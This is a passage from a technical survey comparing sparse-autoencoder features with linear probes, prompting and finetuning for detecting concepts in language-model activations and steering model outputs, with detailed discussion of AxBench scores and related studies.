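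Because the baseline was almost perfect, the SAE could at best have tied it. The task is good evidence that linear probes detect harmful intent well and with little compute, and that the SAE adds errors of its own. It is weaker evidence about tasks on which linear probes struggle, and Kantamneni and colleagues' larger collection is better evidence about those.

The team decided to stop prioritising basic research on SAEs. Smith and colleagues write that their own results alone would not have been enough for this decision, and they cite the negative findings of Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, of Wu and colleagues on steering, and of others on removing knowledge from a model. They think the field has probably invested too much in SAEs, but they expect the method to remain helpful for exploring unexplained behaviour and would return to it if someone made progress on its main faults. In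 the meantime, they planned to study how models change between versions, models deliberately trained to deceive, and reasoning models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) later described the team's wider move towards work that it can check on measurable tasks connected to safety.

### Studies in which SAE classifiers win

Anthropic's *Using dictionary learning features as classifiers* reported the first favourable result in October 2024. On prompts about biological weapons, a classifier using SAE features slightly outperformed one using raw activations. Anthropic trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and included several other datasets in the tests. It also trained some of the SAEs on extra biology text to obtain better biology features, according to the full version in the Transformer Circuits Thread. Anthropic asked readers to treat the result as preliminary.

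Anthropic's classifier takes the maximum of each feature over all the tokens of a prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues use only the last token in their main experiments. Anthropic's baseline likewise takes the maximum of each entry of the raw activation, which is a poor way to summarise raw activations. If two tokens have activations (3,0) and (0,4), the result is (3,4), a vector that neither token had. An SAE feature, unlike a single entry, is supposed to match a concept, so its maximum shows whether the concept occurred anywhere in the text.

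Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline, a probe with attention pooling. It learns two directions, q and v, and computes

score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), with a = softmax(x₁ · q, …, x_T · q),

where xₜ is the activation of token t. The direction q determines how much each token counts, and v determines what the probe looks for there. If one token names a living room and the other 99 are irrelevant, training can adjust q so that nearly all the weight falls on that token.

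They compared the methods on a random sample of 60 datasets. SAE probes that read the last token beat the last-token baselines 2.2% of the time. When the SAE probes took the maximum over all tokens instead, their win rate rose to 19.6%. A further comparison added attention pooling to the baselines and used validation data to choose between last-token and pooled methods on both sides. The SAE win rate then fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from only the SAE probes using the whole text.

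The three percentages match just 1, 9 and 4 wins in 46 datasets, perhaps because the count leaves out ties or failed runs. The drop from 19.6% to 8.7% would then amount to only five datasets. The direction of the change is easy to explain, but its size could well differ in another sample.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues report another success for SAE features in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025). They pool over tokens, set each feature to 1 if it exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, and use the whole dictionary instead of k features. Their classifiers beat the baselines on safety-related datasets. However, Kantamneni and colleagues say that those baselines used a single token, and they found that converting features to 1s and 0s made their own pooled probes worse.

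The strongest evidence for SAE features comes from OpenAI. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with about 512,000 features on activations from GPT-4o. Their classifier takes each feature's maximum over the tokens and keeps the 1,000 features whose averages differ most between classes. It beat a last-token probe on raw activations at detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions, but did worse at classifying the sentiment of film reviews when there were few training examples. They suspect that the last token already summarises the sentiment and that the other tokens mostly add noise. An SAE probe restricted to the last token did better on this task, which supports their explanation.

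They also tried feature values from before the step that sets most of them to zero. With the maximum taken over tokens, these worked as well as the sparse values. Each of these values is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, so without pooling, a linear probe on them amounts to a linear probe on the activation. The SAE therefore contributes a large set of useful directions here, along which to take a maximum. Sparsity may help to find those directions during training, but the classifier works as well without it afterwards. A control with random directions would show how much training the SAE matters.

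Their raw-activation baselines use the last token, the maximum or the average, but not attention pooling. Given the drop that Kantamneni and colleagues saw, part of the advantage might disappear against an attention-pooled probe, but nobody has tested this on GPT-4o.

Tillman and Mossing got less encouraging results on shifted data. They trained classifiers for harassment and violence on English text and tested them on other languages. They also tested transfer between conversations and single messages. In two of four cases, the SAE classifiers did worse on the new data than last-token probes that had performed equally well on familiar data. The SAE classifiers transferred poorly from English to other languages, as the living-room feature did.

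Another method in the same study avoids most of these problems. Tillman and Mossing add a question to the end of the text, such as whether it contains violence, and train an ordinary probe on the last token, where the model gathers the information it needs to answer. This "prompted probing" needs fewer examples than the SAE classifier, matches its performance when examples are plentiful, and transfers at least as well as a probe without the question. But the model has to process each text again, so Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE classifiers for monitoring when that extra computation is impractical and there are resources to train the dictionary beforehand.

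Other favourable claims about SAE features are not based on comparisons with supervised methods. For example, *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) calls SAE-based classification competitive, but compares it only with unsupervised and zero-shot methods. It leaves out supervised probes because they tend to overfit. This is not a flaw in the paper, which does not set out to rank methods, but the result does not show that SAE features outperform linear probes.

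### Would a perfect dictionary win?

A linear probe on raw activations can use any direction, including the one an SAE feature uses to detect its concept. With enough labelled data the probe will find a good direction, so even an excellent SAE could help only by making good directions easier to find or bad ones easier to avoid. A commenter on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* argues that an SAE with no reconstruction error and a clear meaning for every feature might still lose this kind of test, although it would be extremely valuable for working out how a model computes its answers. Smith and colleagues also became less sure that an ideal SAE should win. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case a sparse probe would miss part of it however good the SAE was.

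Artificial data can help show whether an SAE classifier does poorly because its dictionary is faulty or because the target concept is unsuitable. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates activations from a known list of features and uses those features as the targets. Linear probes detect the 4,096 most common features with a mean F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design reaches about 0.88. Since every target is a true feature, this gap comes from the SAEs recovering the features imperfectly, not from vague concepts. The probes were trained on about 1.6 million labelled activations, so the experiment provides little evidence about training on 50 examples.

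*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) finds that SAE features fail to isolate the label when known features occur in new combinations. Methods that search separately for the best sparse explanation of each activation achieve a nearly perfect AUROC. This suggests that part of the problem is the SAE's encoder, which replaces the search with a single fast estimate. According to the paper's full title, linear probes fail in the same way, so the advantage of raw activations may not extend to every kind of shift.

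### Finding faults in a dataset

Each input to an SAE classifier comes with a description, a practical advantage that AUROC does not measure. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated their harmful and harmless prompts very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the main comparison. This also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts and done worse on the shifted set.

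Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of human and AI-written texts. A feature that responds mostly to punctuation distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They could also find the fault without an SAE, by running the raw-activation classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looking at where it scored highest. But that check shows only the classifier's strongest cue, so it could miss a fault that ranks second or third. In their companion post, Kantamneni and Engels say that using the SAE was considerably easier, because public tools already supply descriptions and examples for each feature.

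Their most striking case is CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, and many of its apparent mistakes were on sentences the dataset had mislabelled, such as "He will can go." A majority vote of three language models differed from about 25% of the labels. Measured against that vote, the feature was about as accurate overall as logistic regression on raw activations but much better on the mislabelled sentences, so it must have been worse on the correctly labelled ones. A single feature can learn neither the dataset's errors nor the finer points of grammar that most of the labels get right.

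## Which method best controls what a model writes on AxBench?

Prompting controls the text best among the methods in the original AxBench paper, and it leads by a wide margin on the larger of the two models. It had also come first in November 2024, two months before AxBench, when Bhalla and colleagues compared it with five ways of editing activations. Their experiment was much smaller, but it showed, as AxBench later did with hundreds of concepts, that a direction can detect a concept perfectly and still work poorly for making a model write about it.

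### The comparison of November 2024

Bhalla and colleagues tested SAE features, linear probes, difference-of-means steering vectors, the logit lens and the tuned lens on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. A model's unembedding matrix normally turns the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, so each of its features is a token that anyone can read. The tuned lens first applies a learned linear transformation to the activation. Both lenses only convert activations into token scores, so the team added a (pseudo-)inverse that converts edited scores back into an activation.

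The ten main topics were words or phrases such as "yoga", "snow" and "San Francisco". The 210 prompts were open-ended ("What is your favorite dad joke?"), so almost any topic could fit the answer. An intervention succeeded if the word or phrase appeared in the next 30 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B rated the text's coherence, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on which model wrote the text.

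A strength of 5 means something different for a probe than for a lens, so Bhalla and colleagues compared the methods by the relative size of the edit, ‖x̂′ − x‖ / ‖x‖, where x is the original activation and x̂′ the edited one. A value of 0.5 means the edit is half as long as the activation.

The lenses succeeded about 50 to 60% of the time while coherence stayed within one point of its usual average. SAE features, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits to succeed at a reasonable rate, and damaged the text more. Asking the model to talk about the topic combined success and coherence better than any of the edits. Prompting was also generally ahead on three broader concepts (religious speech, gendered language and French). One edited continuation on religion included the words "the piano is actually a Christian Muslim".

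The measure of success favors the lenses because it checks for a particular word, and the logit lens raises the score of that same word. The team could not use the logit lens for French, which is not a token. The logit lens's good result is therefore evidence about producing named words more than about controlling concepts in general. AxBench leaves out both lenses.

The probes steered poorly, even though they classified the training and test sentences with 100% accuracy for every topic and model.

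### How AxBench scores steering

AxBench tests steering on the same concepts as detection. For each concept, Wu and colleagues draw ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection of general requests to chat assistants. The steered model answers each instruction once at each of 14 strengths, which they call steering factors, in up to 128 tokens. They use five of the instructions to choose the factor with the highest score for that method and concept, and report the score on the other five. Each steering method produces 140 responses per concept, or 70,000 for the 500 concepts of a task.

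The factor multiplies the highest detection score that the direction reaches on the concept's evaluation texts. At factor 1, steering therefore adds about as much of the direction to the activation as the strongest natural example contains. For SAE features, the maximum score comes from Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features and their labels. Prompting and finetuning have no factor to choose, so they need only one response per test instruction.

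An LLM judge rates each response from 0 to 2 on whether the concept is present (c), whether the response follows the instruction (i) and whether the text is fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

overall = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

or 0 if any of the ratings is 0. Ratings of (2,2,1) give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. Ratings of (2,2,0) give 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33. A response with a mediocre 1 for everything scores 1, so it beats one that is excellent in two respects and fails in the third.

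A response scores well under this formula when it works the concept into a fluent answer to the question. A good answer that never mentions the concept scores 0, as does gibberish about the concept. A method with a low average may therefore still score well on some responses. For example, a method that scored 1.5 on 16% of its responses and 0 on the rest would average 0.24, about the same as difference-of-means.

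The task is also harder than the one Bhalla and colleagues set. They avoided prompts unrelated to the topic, such as asking a model to solve an integral when the topic is unicorns, because no sensible answer would involve the topic. On AxBench, a model might have to mention JSON objects while giving good advice on an unrelated subject. Even prompting averages less than half of the maximum score, perhaps partly because some concepts barely fit the instructions they are paired with.

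### The scores

The table shows the mean overall score on each task, using the same column labels as for detection. The last column shows the share of concepts on which a method outscores the SAE's labelled feature, counting ties as half.

| Method | 2B L10 | 2B L20 | 9B L20 | 9B L31 | Mean | Win rate against SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
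| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full finetuning | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference-of-means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| SAE-A | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
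| LAT | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 45.8% |
| PCA | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.105 | 43.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 34.3% |

On the smaller model, prompting and LoReFT score almost the same, averaging 0.715 and 0.712 over the two tasks. Prompting leads overall because its score rises by half on the larger model, while LoReFT's rises only slightly. The score for full finetuning is the least certain, because limited resources meant Wu and colleagues ran it on only 20 concepts and only on the smaller model. Its 0.676 should be compared with prompting's 0.715 on the same two tasks, not with prompting's overall average of 0.894.

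Prompting does not involve a layer, and its two scores differ by only 0.033 on the smaller model and 0.003 on the larger. ReFT-r1's score falls by 0.124 and 0.229 from the earlier layer to the later one, and difference-of-means falls by 0.119 and 0.164. These drops are too large to be explained by differences in the concepts tested. Both methods steer better from the earlier layer, perhaps because more layers remain to incorporate the change into the text.

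In their abstract, Wu and colleagues call ReFT-r1 "competitive on both tasks". For steering, this is fair at layer 10 of the smaller model, where ReFT-r1 scores 0.633 and prompting scores 0.698, but not at layer 31 of the larger model, where ReFT-r1 scores 0.401 and prompting scores 1.072.

The paper's text gives ReFT-r1 and difference-of-means higher win rates against the SAE (88.0% and 61.6%) than its table does (81.8% and 58.7%). The table is more likely to be right, because its averages match its four columns. The 88.0% in the text cannot be the average of ReFT-r1's win rates on the individual tasks, because the highest of those is 85.2%.

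Difference-of-means, a supervised method, has a mean steering score almost 50% higher than that of labelled SAE features, but it beats them on fewer than 60% of concepts. At the later layers, its win rates are only 55.2% and 52.2%. Its advantage is therefore much less consistent for steering than for detection, and both methods score far below ReFT-r1. Jørgensen and Hansen dispute the SAE's low score, arguing that SAEs can outperform simple baselines on this benchmark.

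The benchmark's leaderboard, which Wu and colleagues maintain, also lists later methods. One of them, the 2025 steering method HyperSteer, scores slightly higher than prompting on both tasks for which it has a result (at layer 20, 0.742 against 0.731 on the smaller model and 1.091 against 1.075 on the larger). Outscoring the weaker methods in the table is therefore little evidence that a new steering method works well. *On representation steering* (2025), a post on the first author's Stanford page, recommends starting every comparison from a prompting baseline and avoiding vague claims that adding a single vector is efficient.

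### What happens as the strength rises

With every method, stronger steering makes the model worse at following instructions. As steering gets stronger, the concept rating rises and then falls at the earlier layer of each model, but at the later layers it mostly keeps rising over the range that Wu and colleagues tested.

Suppose weak steering leaves the answer unchanged and scores (0,2,2) for concept, instruction and fluency. Moderate steering adds a passing mention of the concept and scores (1,2,2). Strong steering fills the answer with the concept and scores (2,1,1), and very strong steering produces only repetition and scores (2,0,0). The overall scores are 0, 1.5, 1.2 and 0. The best strength in this example is the moderate one, even though strong steering expresses the concept better.

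Bhalla and colleagues added ReFT-r1 to their comparison after AxBench came out, using directions that AxBench's makers had released for Gemma 2 2B. It was the only method with a higher success rate than the lenses, but the concept can fade when the edit is larger. In their "yoga" example, an edit 0.3 times as long as the activation makes the model describe a start-up that offers a "virtual yoga studio". At 0.5 times, the model repeats a phrase about being in the midst of the forest and the trees, and no longer mentions yoga. The logit lens fails by making the model repeat the word "Yoga", which would satisfy a test that looks only for the word.

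In all four tasks, ReFT-r1 has the highest concept score at any given instruction score. Its lead over the other steering vectors therefore does not come from the use of the harmonic mean or from a lucky choice of steering strength.

The scores don't reflect the work of tuning the steering factor. AxBench generates and judges 70 responses for every concept and method to choose the factor, and someone who wants to steer towards a new concept would have to repeat some of this work. The choice is also noisy because each factor is tried on only five responses. This noise probably hurts a method most if it works only within a narrow range of strengths. AxBench uses separate instructions for the final test, so a factor that did well by luck during tuning doesn't inflate a method's score.

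### How ReFT-r1 learns one direction for two jobs

The name stands for rank-1 representation finetuning, where rank 1 means that the method changes activations along a single direction. Its training combines the aim of a probe with that of a supervised steering vector. Suppose a training response has T tokens with activations h₁ to h_T. The method first computes a detection score for each token,

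aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ · w),

then averages the k highest scores to obtain one number, s, and moves every activation by that amount along the direction:

hᵢ → hᵢ + s w.

Training adjusts w to minimise

−log P(response | instruction, with the activations moved) + λ × (sum of the scores outside the top k).

If k is 2 and four tokens score 8, 6, 1 and 0, then s is 7, the mean of the top two scores, and every activation moves by 7w. The penalty is λ times the sum of the other two scores, which is 1. The penalty discourages the direction from responding weakly to many tokens.

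The first term links detection to steering. If a response expresses the concept, steering towards the concept should make that response more probable, so training favours a w that scores high on it and changes the output in the right way. If a response lacks the concept, the same steering would make it less probable, so the loss is lowest when w scores near zero and barely moves the activations. High scores on the positive examples don't reduce this term if the direction detects the concept but does not affect the output.

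Training on the output is not enough by itself, however. The supervised steering vector is also trained to make the positive responses more probable, yet it has the lowest steering score of all, 0.026. Its length could explain part of this poor result, though nobody has published a test of that. Wu and colleagues fix the length of the other directions at 1 but leave this one free, because they found a version of length 1 hard to steer with. AxBench multiplies the vector by the steering factor and by the highest detection score, which also grows in proportion to the vector's length, so the total push grows with the square of the length. A vector of length 5 would move the activations 25 times as far as a vector of length 1 in the same direction, and the 14 factors might then miss the useful range altogether.

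### Why a good detector can steer badly

The linear probe detects concepts with a mean AUROC of 0.940 and has an overall steering score of 0.098. PCA is much worse at detecting concepts, with a mean AUROC of 0.652, but steers slightly better. Wu and colleagues report this mismatch but don't test its cause, so the explanations below are proposals.

The first is geometric. In the earlier formality example, an activation has the form (concept + noise, noise), so the best detector is (1,−1). The concept, however, moves activations along (1,0), and later layers have presumably learned to respond to movement in that direction. But a push of length 1 along the detector's direction raises the first entry by only 0.71 and lowers the second by the same amount.

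More generally, if the activations of both groups have roughly a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear detector is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations with and without the concept. Difference-of-means uses μ₊ − μ₋ alone. The factor Σ⁻¹ turns the detector towards combinations of entries in which unrelated variation cancels out. The two directions coincide if all entries vary independently and by the same amount, which is unlikely in a language model.

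The loss is tolerable with two entries but can be severe with thousands. Suppose the first entry contains the concept plus 99 independent sources of noise, and each source also has its own entry. The ideal detector has a weight of 1 on the first entry and −1 on each of the 99 noise entries, so its length is √100 = 10. If we rescale it to length 1, a push of length 1 along it moves the concept's entry by only 0.1.

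AxBench's way of setting the strength would make this worse. If the concept adds an amount c to the first entry, the rescaled detector gives the text a score of c/10, so factor 1 produces a push of length c/10. Only a tenth of that push reaches the concept's entry, which moves by c/100. Moving it by the natural amount c would take a factor of 100, but the factors in the published plots range from roughly 0.3 to 3. Even if the benchmark allowed a factor of 100, the push would be ten times as long as the natural change and would go almost entirely into the other 99 entries. A real probe will not be this extreme, but the example shows how a detector that makes no errors could have almost no effect on the text when used for steering.

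There are two reasons to doubt that this is the whole explanation. First, a probe that cancels noise should detect concepts better than difference-of-means, but the two are tied on AxBench. Perhaps the concepts are so easy to detect that cancelling noise hardly helps, or overfitting to the probe's 144 training examples offsets the gain. Second, Bhalla and colleagues measured the angles between probes and steering vectors on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B and found that they point in similar directions. They trained on pairs of contrasting sentences, so AxBench's probes may behave differently. Measuring the same angle for AxBench's directions would be an easy way to check.

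Bhalla and colleagues blame the poor steering of their own probes and steering vectors on spurious correlations in the training data. AxBench's positive and negative examples also differ in genre and authorship. A direction that relied on these differences would detect well, but steering along it would make the text more like GPT-4o-mini's output without adding the concept. This problem affects both difference-of-means and the probe, so it could help explain why both do badly compared with ReFT-r1. It explains less well why the probe is the worse of the two.

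Another possibility is that the directions that represent what a model has read differ from those that control what it writes. Bhalla and colleagues measured the angles in two models and found that the lens directions were almost perpendicular to those of the SAEs, probes and steering vectors, even where all the interventions succeeded. They suggest that SAEs, probes and steering vectors tend to capture tokens the model has already read, whereas a lens captures the next token. For example, an activation after the word "yoga" may encode that yoga has come up, but strengthening that information need not make the model more likely to write the word again.

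Whatever the cause, one of AxBench's side experiments shows that steering needs a more accurate direction than detection does. Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 directions for about 16,000 concepts and then finetuned Gemma 2 2B to predict the direction from the concept's written description. For the 500 test concepts, which they had kept out of this training, the predicted directions were almost as good at detection as the originals:

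| Task | Detection, trained | Detection, predicted | Steering, trained | Steering, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B L20 | 0.965 | 0.945 | 0.509 | 0.415 |
| 9B L20 | 0.966 | 0.965 | 0.630 | 0.466 |

On the larger model, the AUROC falls by only 0.001 while the steering score falls by about a quarter. An imprecise direction can still rank texts correctly, but steering along it also changes the activation in ways unrelated to the concept.

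The two SAE variants fit the same pattern. SAE-A detects concepts far better than the SAE's labelled feature but steers slightly worse, scoring 0.157 against 0.165. SAE-A uses labelled examples to choose the feature that best recognises a concept in existing text, without testing how turning that feature up changes the model's output.

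## Did SAEs lose because of the method, or because of how features were chosen?

The choice of features explains part of the SAEs' poor steering on AxBench, but no selection method has yet made them steer as well as prompting there. Each AxBench concept comes from the written label of one SAE feature, and the SAE steers with that feature whether or not it affects the output. Wu and colleagues plan to add tasks as better labelling techniques emerge.

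The labels come from texts that activate the feature, so they tend to describe the words it responds to. Choosing the feature that best detects the concept, as SAE-A does, doesn't help steering either. Choosing better features for steering probably requires measuring their effect on the output.

### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which capture patterns in the text a model reads, from output features, which promote particular tokens in the text it writes. They apply the logit lens to a feature's decoder direction and list the 20 tokens that the direction favours most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score requires an intervention:

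1. The model reads a neutral opening, "In my experience,".
2. The feature's activation goes up by ten times the largest feature activation on that text.
3. Among the 20 listed tokens, the one that the model now ranks highest as the next token has rank r and probability p.
4. The score is (1 − r/|V|) × p, minus the same quantity without the intervention, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary.

Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the first factor is almost 1 for any token ranked near the top. The output score is then nearly equal to the probability of the highest-ranked token. That probability is close to zero without the intervention, so one pass through the model per feature is enough.

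A feature in layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B has forms of the word "hair" at the top of its list, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength makes the model continue "She saw" with a girl whose hair is a mess. A feature in layer 8 has forms of "primary" on its list, an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Moderate steering with this feature has no visible effect, and strong steering makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

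In both Gemma 2 models, input features are common in the first half of the layers and output features in the last third. Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. A label based on what activates a feature is therefore often a poor guide to what amplifying it does.

To test the output score, Arad and colleagues had the model continue 50 short openings and counted how many listed tokens appeared. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score above 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no gain. The gain is partly a result of the test's design, since the score and the count use the same list of tokens. AxBench is a more independent test because its judge checks the text for the concept described by the label.

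### What the filter changed on AxBench

Arad and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B with the features behind AxBench's concepts and then dropped those with low output scores:

| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| At least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| At least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| At least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

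With the strictest filter, the SAE beats ReFT-r1 (0.401) at layer 31 and becomes the best representation-based method there. At layer 20, it scores 0.546, which Arad and colleagues report as 90.7% of the best method's performance. That percentage matches a comparison with LoRA (0.602), but the best representation-based method at that layer is ReFT-r1 (0.630), and the SAE reaches 86.7% of its score. Prompting scores above 1.07 at both layers.

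Even without a filter (the first row of the table), the SAE scores 0.387 at layer 31, compared with 0.140 in the original benchmark. About three quarters of the total rise at that layer comes before any filtering, and the unfiltered SAE nearly matches ReFT-r1's published score. At layer 20, most of the rise comes from the filter.

Arad and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered scores are higher because of different instructions or an unstable judge. They matched the instructions to each concept's genre, which may make the concepts easier to include, and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. They also averaged each rating over a concept's five test responses before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each response first.

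The order of averaging can make a large difference. Suppose one response has ratings of (2,0,2) for concept, instruction and fluency, and another has (0,2,2). The harmonic mean of each is 0, so AxBench's average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives (1,1,2), whose harmonic mean is 1.2, although neither response mentioned the concept while following the instruction. Averaging first can never give a lower score. The scores for ReFT-r1, LoRA and prompting come from the original paper and were not calculated this way, so the win at layer 31 is not a like-for-like result.

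### Score against coverage

The comparison between filtered and unfiltered features is fairer, because both use the same procedure. In that comparison, filtering raises the score by 0.253 at layer 20 and 0.083 at layer 31. But AxBench supplies one feature per concept, so dropping a feature also drops its concept. The table does not show how many concepts remain at each threshold. In the wider sample from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features.

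Suppose an SAE scores 1.0 on two of ten concepts and 0.1 on the other eight. Its average is 0.28, but a filter that keeps only the two good concepts raises it to 1.0. Another method that scores 0.6 on all ten then looks worse, although it does better on eight of them. The share of concepts that a filter keeps is its coverage, here 20%. Plotting the average score at every level of coverage shows whether a filter ranks the good features first. A useless filter gives a roughly flat line at the unfiltered average.

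In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) drew such curves for 500 AxBench concepts at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Their system, DAFI, is a language-model agent that describes separately what activates a feature and what the feature promotes, then how the two are connected. An LLM judge uses these descriptions to predict which features will steer well. The baseline is the output-score filter, and both filters use the same generated texts and scores.

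The area under DAFI's curve is 30.5% larger than under the output score's, and DAFI improves by 23.2% on no filtering, where the average is 0.140. If both percentages refer to area, DAFI's curve has an average height of about 0.17 and the output score's about 0.13. The output score would then do slightly worse than dropping concepts at random. Even DAFI's average is less than a quarter of prompting's published score at this layer, 0.731.

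Liu and colleagues do not think this refutes the earlier result, because the model, judge, instructions and rule for choosing the steering strength all differ. For each feature, Arad and colleagues pick the strength with the highest ratio of listed tokens to perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is. On the smaller model's texts, that rule gives an average of 0.105, compared with 0.140 for AxBench's rule. Nobody has tested the filter on the larger model under AxBench's procedure.

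DAFI also provides some of the best evidence that labels are part of the problem. Among 215 features with reliable descriptions of both input and output, the two descriptions had the same core meaning in only 29.3%, were different but related in 63.7%, and had no clear connection in 7%. One feature responds to currency terms but promotes words such as "Somalia", "Iraqi" and "Mexican". A benchmark that used this feature to steer towards "currency and exchange rates" might give it a low concept rating even though its effect is consistent. The percentages are approximate because a language model helped to classify the pairs and the sample includes only features that DAFI could describe well.

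DAFI uses about 758,000 tokens of language-model text per feature, or roughly 380 million for 500 features. The output score takes about six seconds per feature on one GPU. These requirements weaken the case for SAEs as a source of ready-made steering directions that takes little compute, at least for users who can already name the concept they want.

### New labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen replace the machine-written labels instead. Their source is Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". The method has six steps:

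1. They run posts from 11 forums, including ones on cooking, law and sports, through Gemma 2 9B and its SAE.
2. For each feature and post, they compute the share of tokens on which the feature is active. The feature predicts a tag if this share exceeds a threshold, which they vary from 5% to 95%.
3. They score every pair of feature and tag by calibrated F1, using the best threshold for that pair.
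4. They remove rare tags, with 50 posts as the cut-off, and features with an output score below 0.001.
5. They keep the 50 pairs with the highest calibrated F1.
6. They steer with each feature at 20 strengths on 20 instructions, and choose the strength for each pair separately.

Ordinary F1 depends on how common a tag is, so it does not allow a fair comparison between tags. Calibrated F1 estimates what the score would be if every tag had the same frequency π₀:

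calibrated F1 = 2TP / (2TP + c × FP + FN), with c = [(1 − π₀)/π₀] × [π/(1 − π)].

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses. π is the tag's actual frequency, and Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001. For a tag on 100 of 10,000 posts, c is about 10, so each false alarm counts about ten times.

Suppose a low threshold finds 60 of the 100 tagged posts with 20 false alarms, and a high threshold finds 40 with 2 false alarms. The low threshold has a higher ordinary F1 (0.67 against 0.56) but a lower calibrated F1 (0.33 against 0.50). Calibrated F1 is stricter because users often leave out tags for secondary topics. A post that mentions Europe in passing may have no "europe" tag, and a high threshold helps restrict the match to posts mainly about the topic.

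Even at the lowest threshold, step 2 keeps only features that are active on more than one token in 20. A feature that responds only to the word "baseball" would rarely qualify, but one that stays active throughout a discussion of the game would. The method therefore favours features for broad topics over those for single words, which may partly explain why its features steer well.

On several forums, the selected features average an overall score close to AxBench's published score for LoRA. Prompting still scores higher, and its score also improves on the new labels. The gap mostly closes on the concept rating alone, so the remaining difference is largely in fluency and following instructions. When steered with a feature for alcohol, the model translates "good evening" correctly into French and then adds a warning about excessive drinking. With a feature for China, it answers a question about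 sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, which scores 0 because it ignores the question. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research than in products.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because LoRA's score comes from AxBench's original concepts, and nobody trained it on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on the original concepts, perhaps because the tags are simpler, and LoRA or difference-of-means might improve as well. The paper's title says that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but showing this for trained methods would require running them on the same tags.

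Coverage is also a problem here. The dictionary has about 131,000 features, and the evaluation uses only the 50 best matches. The method gives users a tested steering direction for those topics, but the evaluation provides little evidence about steering toward an arbitrary concept, which is what AxBench tries to measure.

Two control experiments by Jørgensen and Hansen help separate the possible causes of the improvement. In the first, they used 100 random features with their original Neuronpedia labels. The results were largely consistent with AxBench's low SAE scores, so the steering procedure alone does not explain the gain. In the second, they restored the selected features' original labels. These features still steered better than random ones, even without the output-score filter, so selecting features by their activity on human-tagged posts helps even without the new labels. It is unclear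 how much of the remaining gain comes from more accurate labels and how much from easier concepts.

Removing the output-score filter lowers performance only modestly, which fits the weak result on the smaller model. This is still somewhat surprising, because the rest of the selection uses only what activates a feature, and SAE-A's choice on that basis did not help steering. Possibly the results differ because SAE-A needs only one highly activated token per text, while the Stack Exchange method requires sustained activity.

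Human tags can also be imprecise. A feature tagged "training" on the sports forum made the model draw a house out of the word "hypertrophy" (muscle growth), and the judge gave the output 0 for the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen list this as a failure of AxBench's judging, but "training" may also be too broad a name for the feature.

They tuned the method on seven forums at layer 32, leaving out the other four forums and layer 17. The results were broadly similar across forums, so the method also seems to work where they didn't tune it. However, they failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a public collection of SAEs for that model.

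### Did AxBench use one strength for every feature?

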